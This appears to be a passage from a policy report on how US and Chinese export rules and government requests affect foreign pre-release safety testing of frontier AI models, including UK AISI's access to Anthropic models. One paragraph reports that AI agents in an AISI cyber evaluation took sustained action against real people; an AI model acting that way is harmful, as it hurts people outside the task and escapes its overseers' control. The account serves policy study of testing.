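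On 14 June, the European Commission objected to the unequal treatment of Europeans, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Semafor found other allied officials frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. It also described a concern that bears on the legal case for a worldwide order: American officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

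### The powers behind the letter

In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) therefore found nothing new in the method, but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

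One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, part of the Export Administration Regulations. Paragraph (b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few others under US embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. The list does not include the United Kingdom or any EU country.

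Lutnick nevertheless restricted exports to every country. The best defence of this is the risk of diversion, in which a user in a friendly country passes on the model's output or a hostile intelligence service poses as such a user. The worry about the South Korean company fits this explanation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give the alleged risk a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Diversion to Chinese military intelligence through a British government laboratory is also unlikely.

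Officials review licence applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so a company that applied on behalf of a foreign laboratory would start at a disadvantage. The section allows only one licence exception, for certain exports by or to US government agencies, and a foreign safety institute does not qualify for it.

The other provision is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". In the text on FindLaw, subsection (a) describes an interagency process that must include a public comment period.

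Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it. Kessler later told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency review that licence applications go through. His answer was about such letters in general and doesn't show that anyone had identified the two models under subsection (a) before Lutnick relied on a power that requires that identification.

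The statute also bars the department from using this power to control anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as publications from sanctions (§ 4817(b)(4)). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest legal analysis of the order, treats this protection as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. But the cross-reference in § 4817 brings it into the provision that Lutnick cited. No court decided in this case whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials.

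### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even a valid letter can require a licence only for an act that the regulations count as an export or transfer. The sentence quoted from Lutnick's letter mentions exports, re-exports and transfers, but not access. If using a model on Anthropic's servers isn't any of those three, the company could arguably have kept serving foreign customers. But it would have risked prosecution, and the department clearly thought the letter covered access, since Lutnick wrote on 26 June of permitting partners "to access" Mythos 5.

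The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include shipments and transmissions out of the United States, as well as "deemed exports", which are releases of "technology" or source code to foreign persons inside the country. A deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher born in China who later became a British citizen counts as British. The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, US permanent residents or "protected individuals", a group that includes many refugees.

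*15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016) defines "release." A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. Using a password or similar information to cause a release needs the same authorisation.

A tester with hosted access types a prompt and receives an answer. The model weights, the learned numbers that together with the architecture make up a working model, stay on the developer's servers, and the tester never sees them or the source code. Only the prompt and the answer cross the border. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling this exchange a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". It cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

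BIS had taken the same view of cloud software for years. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the agency's website when the order arrived, and businesses had widely relied on them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

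The department did not publish a defence of its reading, but commentators have suggested two. One relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities in this way. The department could argue that if enough access lets someone reproduce a model, giving access amounts to handing the model over.

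Harvard Law Review responds by comparing model access to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. A skilled engineer can recover source code from object code with a lot of work, yet § 734.13 expressly excludes object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, model access shouldn't count as a release just because the model could be distilled. The comparison is closest for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. It also suggests a narrower remedy, because an evaluator who sends a few thousand prompts under contract is easy to distinguish from someone copying the model.

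The other defence treats a model's answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answers can meet this definition. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without tricks. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled defence data in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers worked, and it applied the State Department's arms rules rather than Commerce's, though the two sets of rules define controlled information in similar ways.

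If a model gives export-controlled information to a foreign user, the developer is probably the exporter, because it decides who can use the model. Just Security adds that civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even when the user tricked the model.

This argument is stronger than the one from distillation, but it justifies controls on particular answers and does not easily justify controls on a whole model. Lutnick didn't say which controlled items the models' answers might help someone develop. Most answers provide no such help, and many repeat published information, which the rules generally exempt. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a claim Anthropic disputed.

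The argument about answers, however, is the bigger problem for testers. Ordinary customers rarely ask for controlled information, but red-teamers try to obtain the answers that safeguards should block. A foreign evaluator checking whether a model can design a weapon component could receive a controlled export even if hosted access is itself lawful.

Fable 5 was also arguably outside the regulations altogether. Section 734.7 exempts widely disseminated software, and Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic. But Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without distributing its weights, so the model may not count as disseminated. The department would have trouble making that objection, because it was itself treating use of the model as equivalent to receiving it. The exemption would not cover Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners.

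The published rules and opinions better support the view that ordinary hosted access is not an export. The department could still try to restrict that access in other ways. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could add a control to a temporary category of its control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Treasury sanctions already cover some cloud services to Russia, but under a different statute that has its own protection for informational materials.

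### How handing over weights differs

Sending a foreign laboratory a copy of a model's weights transmits the model itself out of the country. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release of technology. Under § 734.15, giving a foreign tester a password that opens the files would have the same effect as sending them.

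Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added certain model weights to the control list, under the code 4E091. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and it had not replaced the control on weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

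Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describe it as a control that BIS does not enforce. The difference could matter later, because an agency can resume enforcing an existing rule faster than it can write a new one. A company that plans to send weights abroad should ask BIS for written confirmation.

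### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American legal technology company had built its platform on Fable 5, and its developers in Canada lost access. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

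Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal. No judge ruled on whether hosted access is an export, and the department has not given up its position. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

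An eighteen-day order is hard to challenge in court. A company that depends on the department's goodwill has little reason to sue, and a customer no longer has a reason to once service resumes. A signatory should therefore plan for another letter, even if it thinks the first was unlawful.

### Which testers would need a licence

The table covers a company that has received a letter as broad as the one of 12 June, assuming BIS had the power to send it. "US persons" are citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals. The columns differ only in whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

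| Tester and form of access | If hosted access is not an export | If it is |
|---|---|---|
| US persons in the United States, any form of access | No licence | No licence |
| Foreign employee of a US testing firm, hosted access in the United States | No licence, except perhaps for controlled answers | Licence |
| Foreign laboratory such as UK AISI, hosted access from abroad | No licence, except perhaps for controlled answers | Licence |
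| Foreign tester who inspects weights or source code in the United States | Licence | Licence |
| Foreign laboratory that receives a copy of the weights | Licence | Licence |

Without such a letter, hosted testing by UK AISI currently needs no special licence on either view, although embargoes and the rules on controlled information still apply. Because the letters are private, a foreign tester may lose access without learning that a letter exists.

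As in Alder's case, an American testing firm can satisfy a general promise of outside evaluation, but a letter this broad would require the firm to limit the work to US persons. This may make the evaluation worse, because the most experienced testers of a particular danger may be foreign. The letter does not affect tests that a foreign institute had already completed, since the requirement of 12 June applied only to future exports. This is a good reason to schedule foreign testing early.

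*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. It also notes that evaluators and companies have not agreed on what "adequate" access means. Both readings treat letting a foreign tester examine the weights as an export. Where possible, the company can instead run the tester's experiment on its own servers, check the results for controlled information, and send them back.

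### How nationality screening would work

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in 90 minutes. Sorting a few dozen testers is much easier, because the company can identify them before the work starts. It still has to check each tester's citizenship and location, because the letter covered both, and an internet address gives a rough location but does not show citizenship. A Canadian working in Boston would have needed a licence as a foreign person, and an American working in London would have needed one because the model's destination was abroad.

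The developer would ask each tester for proof of citizenship, permanent residence or protected status, and record where the person will work. Each tester then needs an individual account, because a shared key would let an unscreened colleague use the model unnoticed. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also warns about indirect use. A testing firm may have connected the model to internal tools or automated agents that send it requests from foreign employees, contractors or affiliates. The developer should require the firm to list these connections and block any that it cannot restrict to approved people.

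Universities and defence contractors already manage similar problems with technology control plans. Just Security recommends these for foreign employees who use unreleased models inside AI companies. Such a plan combines personnel screening with logs of each person's use, physical and digital security, training and regular audits. An outside evaluator could adopt the same plan, and the logs would also help show whether a foreign tester had received a controlled answer.

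Screening the public would be far more intrusive. HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 returned only after a nationality check was introduced. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned no such check and said the model would be available to users globally, so SC Media UK may have mistaken the policy change for a working system.

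The exemption of 26 June offers a simpler arrangement for testers. The department approved organisations by name and included their foreign employees, so nobody had to apply for each person separately. A developer that receives a similar letter could ask for its outside evaluators, including UK AISI, to be listed from the start.

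## When the home government asks a company to hold a model back

A government can also keep a model from foreign testers without a licence requirement, by asking the developer to wait. The Commerce Department called Alder, the invented company, with such a request, which Alder could lawfully have ignored. OpenAI received a request to limit a launch in June 2026, and by September the White House had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI. The export order of 12 June had recently shut down two of Anthropic's models, so both companies had more reason than Alder to comply.

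### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order. Most of it concerns defending American computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Under section 3, federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

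The order doesn't mention foreign governments or foreign testers, and it doesn't exclude UK AISI from testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. If UK AISI also counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the framework would let American officials test first and the British afterwards. If it doesn't, the order leaves the timing of British tests open.

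Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore turn to its export powers ten days later without breaching the order's text, though doing so was at odds with its spirit. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls this a "stark contradiction". A company cannot sue on the disclaimer either, because section 5 also rules out any enforceable right against the government.

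Lawyers advised their clients to take the scheme seriously anyway. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the classified tests and government-managed review period behind it. Another firm, Skadden, suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, followed up on 13 October with *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Its list of unknowns includes which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer may know the answers if it has seen the text, but foreign testers who haven't seen it can't check a developer's claim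 that the framework prevents sharing.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the export order. Instead, it released the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The company wrote that it was "starting with a limited preview" at the government's request, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

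The delay broke no safety pledge, because the Seoul commitments contain no promise to release a model. But it showed, more than a month before the framework was due, that the government would make such requests and that a large developer would accept one. By 18 July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that dictated which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

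### How UK AISI lost access and regained it

UK AISI can test models before release only if their developers consent. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

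On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are one model with different safeguards, like their predecessors, and only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1 directly. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute until after release.

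Outside testing of Mythos 5.1 continued without UK AISI. The American evaluator METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days as part of its assessment of how well it could do AI research. UK AISI could use Fable 5.1 once it was public, but Fable's safeguards block many of the questions about cyberattacks and biology that a tester of dangerous abilities would ask.

Anthropic gave no public reason. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to the institute's critical findings about Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the news caused concern in the British government and at the institute. In public, ministers' spokespeople were more diplomatic. A Cabinet Office statement said the institute still worked closely with its partners, "including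 Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The spokesperson also said the UK would "continue to test the most advanced models", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Both companies declined to comment. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

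It isn't clear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects it with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, citing Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic's own announcement partly supports this, since the company said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was coordinating with the government to admit others, including international partners.

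In a later account, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that the request came in September and led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic must have decided against British pre-release testing before the launch on 1 September. Either the request came earlier than Butcher says, or the company had another reason for that decision.

One possible explanation is the institute's own safety record that summer. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. A developer might well hesitate to send the institute a stronger model in those circumstances. But Anthropic never gave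 this as its reason, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra during the same period.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and would let developers give UK AISI early access. Reuters, whose report ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), got no immediate response from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the reversal also covered Google DeepMind.

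Pre-release testing did resume, at least for Anthropic's models. The company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it, has a section on UK AISI's testing, which Mowshowitz reviewed two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 2 December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its pre-deployment tests. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), covers such tests since May. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), says the institute had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

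The British may have had less time than the Americans. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release. If UK AISI had to wait until the reported reversal, it had about four weeks.

### The case for testing in the United States first

The White House wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason, because Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and a government that learns early what a new model can break has a chance to repair its own systems first. Each additional tester could also leak a working attack. UK AISI's incident is evidence that even a well-funded government laboratory can lose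 control of a test.

However, the reason supports a short delay, not an indefinite one. Trump's executive order set 30 days as enough time for the government's review. The reason also applies mainly to hacking. Much of UK AISI's work, such as its research on whether people can monitor AI agents, has little to do with vulnerabilities in American networks.

Delaying British tests also harms American security. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings on Mythos Preview, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote on X that the institute had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". The American government could also have gone first by starting its own tests sooner. The Congressional Research Service mentions earlier agreements under which the standards agency that houses CAISI could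 receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The senior official who explained the request to Politico gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies." That reason is a claim to priority and would justify the same request even for a model with no hacking ability. The official also said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits that account only if American officials had already tested the model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, saw the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as the start of a trend of Washington treating its lead in AI as a security asset. The reversal a month later is evidence against that prediction but doesn't refute it.

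### Whether such a request amounts to an order

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's requests are voluntary "in name only". On this view, the export order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and a company that receives a request knows what may follow if it refuses.

The argument is strongest for GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to limit the model's launch just after the government had forced a competitor to shut down its best models, so OpenAI could reasonably fear a similar letter. Even a letter that a court later rejected could have delayed the launch for weeks.

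It is weaker for the September request. The press reports mention no threat of export controls, and the Commerce Department, not the National Cyber Director, has the power to impose them. The administration also reportedly gave way after a foreign minister lobbied against the request, which suggests it was open to negotiation. However, Anthropic had particular reason to be careful because it was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk".

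Foreign state compulsion has two conditions: likely severe sanctions and a good-faith attempt to avoid the conflict. Courts developed them for the commands of foreign governments, but they suggest a workable test here too. A developer could meet the first condition by producing a written threat, or a note of a call in which an official mentioned a licence requirement. General fear of the administration would not be enough. To meet the second, it could show that it had offered American officials earlier access, or had asked permission to let the British test for dangers other than hacking.

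Nothing that OpenAI or Anthropic has published meets this test. It is more accurate to say they chose to comply under pressure. That choice may have been sensible, particularly for a two-week delay.

The difference between a request and a prohibition matters legally in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. A federal prohibition would override that duty, but a request from a White House official would not. A company whose framework promised British testing of every model would therefore have to change the framework and publish its reasons before it could drop a test at the official's request.

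The Seoul commitments are less strict, and Anthropic could cite METR's work on Mythos 5.1 as outside evaluation. METR's assessment of AI research ability is a poor replacement for British tests of cyberattacks, but the commitments don't require an equivalent.

A company that holds a model back at its government's request should say so publicly. Signatories of the Seoul text promised to explain changes in their approach publicly, and without an explanation, readers of a safety report will assume that a missing tester had no interest in the model or found nothing. OpenAI met this standard in June when it told customers that the government had asked for the limited preview. Anthropic only partly met it in September, when it announced that American organisations came first and that it was coordinating with the government, but did not say whether the government had asked it to keep the model from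 British testers.

Companies may worry that being open about these requests will annoy the officials their next launch depends on. OpenAI's experience is mildly reassuring, since the administration cleared GPT-5.6 twelve days after Altman publicly complained about the request.

### What the company should record

A request leaves no licence application or formal order, so the company should keep its own record of who asked, under what authority, how long it was asked to hold the model back, and what it told the tester. The public record of the two cases in 2026 contains little on any of these four points.

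| What to record | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | UK AISI's access, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | "The US government"; OpenAI's quoted statements name no agency | Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico |
| Under what authority | None given in the quoted statements | None reported |
| For how long | No end date in the quoted statements; clearance came after 12 days | Until US testing was complete; reportedly reversed by 11 October |
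| What the company told those affected | Announced the request publicly | Declined to comment to reporters; any private explanation to UK AISI is unknown |

The simplest method is to reply to the official in writing the same day. The company explains how it understands the request, lists the models and testers covered, and asks the official to correct any mistakes. It should also ask which law or framework the request relies on and what will happen if it declines. If the official cites a binding power, the company has a legal obstacle to examine. If the official cites the unpublished framework instead, the company should ask for the relevant passage, because participation is voluntary and the framework may not mention foreign testers.

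The request's end date matters as much as the authority behind it. If the official doesn't give one, the company can propose the order's 30 days and say that it will give the tester access after that unless it hears a legal reason not to. Without an end date, the wait can last until the model is on sale, when it is too late for pre-release testing.

The company should promptly tell the tester that a government request caused the delay, that it has received no legal order, and when it will review the decision. If the official asks the company to keep the request secret, the company should ask whether any law requires secrecy, because without one the official is only making another request. A government laboratory that knows the reason for the delay can ask its ministers to intervene, as Narayan reportedly did for UK AISI.

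## Model access under China's export rules and the US Entity List

Zhipu, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul. Chinese and American export rules both affect how foreigners can test its models. In October 2026 China proposed requiring licences to transfer its most advanced AI models abroad, which would limit what foreign testers can receive from Zhipu. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, and Americans have since needed a licence to send it almost any unpublished technology, which limits what American testers can share with the company.

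### What Zhipu has published under the pledge

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, Zhipu had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, according to METR's list. Outsiders therefore could not see which risks the company considered intolerable or what it would do about them.

Zhipu has been more open with its models. It published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and a technical report in August. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the company's later GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Zhipu keeps some of its other models closed.

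Anyone can download published weights and test them without the developer's permission, as the American testing body CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. This is outside evaluation, but it starts after release, and a developer can't recall weights if testers find something dangerous. The Seoul text also asks companies to assess risks before deployment.

Export law is a weak justification for Zhipu's missing framework, because Zhipu could write one without revealing how to build a model. The Chinese proposal came twenty months after the deadline, and the US listing restricts what others send to Zhipu, not what Zhipu publishes.

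A lack of domestic pressure is a more likely explanation. After visiting a major AI conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with government rules. The authorities concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. A voluntary framework about catastrophic risks would be a low priority in such a system, although this account describes the industry in general and not Zhipu's decision.

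### How China controls technology exports

China's Commerce Ministry and its Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence; other technologies are generally free to export. The July 2025 revision was the catalogue's fourth, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the revision covered technologies such as gallium extraction and battery cathode materials. Under the Commerce Ministry's notice, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), technologies with both civilian and military uses fall under separate export controls, so a company has to check both sets of rules.

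Licensing under China's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export has two stages. The company first applies for a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days, and cannot negotiate the substance of a deal until it has the letter. It then submits the signed contract and can wait another 15 working days for the licence. Together the two waits can total nine weeks, which may be tolerable for the sale of a production process but is very long for a test before release. For comparison, METR had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for only ten business days.

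The same regulations define a technology export as any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including technical services and the transfer of trade secrets. The definition has no exception for safety testing.

### From the July talks to the October proposal

In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. According to people who described the talks to Reuters, officials considered limits on closed and more open models, including some not yet released. They also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the national security law. The scope of the limits was undecided, and they might have applied only to future models.

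Later in July, the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights, as Graylin and colleagues reported from Shanghai. Graylin suggested three explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard about the policy, officials disagreed about it, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

The October proposal fits the third explanation best. On 16 October the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (商务部 [Commerce Ministry], 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. The proposal was still a draft when the comment period closed on 15 November, so a company should look for a final version before relying on its details.

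A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions, according to an analysis of the draft's annex in the Chinese magazine 南风窗:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights);
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The last condition is hard to apply to safety testing before release. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking, so its developer would have to guess whether the test needs a licence. The ranking can also change between the application and the test. Z.ai could face this problem with a successor to GLM-5.2 even if the model stayed below the other two thresholds.

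The draft also restricts the export of models trained on "important data" and prohibits the export of those trained on "core data", two categories in Chinese law for information that affects national security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) confirms that the prohibition covers the core technologies of models trained on core data.

Separate thresholds cover AI agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps with specified accuracy and success rates, and systems that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once. 南风窗 names Zhipu, Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot as companies that could need a licence to transfer their agents abroad or install them there. An agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would fall under the prohibition if it performed well enough.

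### How the proposal separates use from transfer

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry explained in a Q&A published by the state broadcaster that the main question under the export rules is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but it is not an export to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app, an online software service or an API, which lets other programs send prompts to the developer's servers. The spokesperson also excluded lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

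AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while the government watches transfers more closely. Foreign testers benefit from the same distinction because the ministry's explanation does not depend on whether the user is a customer or an evaluator.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as subject to its licensing power, although its published rules and earlier opinions suggested otherwise. The Chinese proposal does not control hosted use of restricted models but requires a license to transfer them. On paper, a foreign tester with hosted access therefore has a clearer legal position with a Chinese model than with an American one.

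Some transfers would receive an automatic licence or similar treatment, which the spokesperson described as making export possible almost as soon as a company reports it. These include:

- releasing AI technology as open source;
- deploying a model on the company's own cloud servers abroad;
- joint research that uses foreign resources;
- taking part in the development of international standards.

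The ministry also promised extra support for transfers among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries founded in July. Its founders reportedly include Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy, so the extra support would not help UK AISI.

### Registration before the rules take effect

Since 16 October, without waiting for the final catalogue, China has required companies to register before they export any technology in the draft's annex. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, including for exports that had already begun. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is in the annex. The registration form covers the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

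The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notifying a company. Like an American "is informed" letter, such a notice can apply to a single company without a change to the general rule, but it requires registration rather than a licence.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that both companies had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

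The post suggests that registration is quick, at least for companies that publish their weights. It does not show that the ministry reviewed the safety of their models or gave them permanent permission. The announcement describes a duty to submit information but sets no standard for approval. The registration rules apply to both MiniMax, which is a Seoul signatory, and DeepSeek, which is not.

### Three ways to test a Z.ai model

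Suppose Z.ai has an unreleased model above one of the thresholds and wants UK AISI to test it. The table shows how the rules would apply to different kinds of access and includes published weights for comparison.

| Form of access | Before the new catalogue takes effect | Under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an API | No registration, unless the ministry requires it | Outside the controls if the model is only restricted |
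| A copy of weights that are already public | No registration | Outside the controls |
| A copy of unreleased weights on the institute's servers | Registration if Z.ai licenses their use abroad | Licence |
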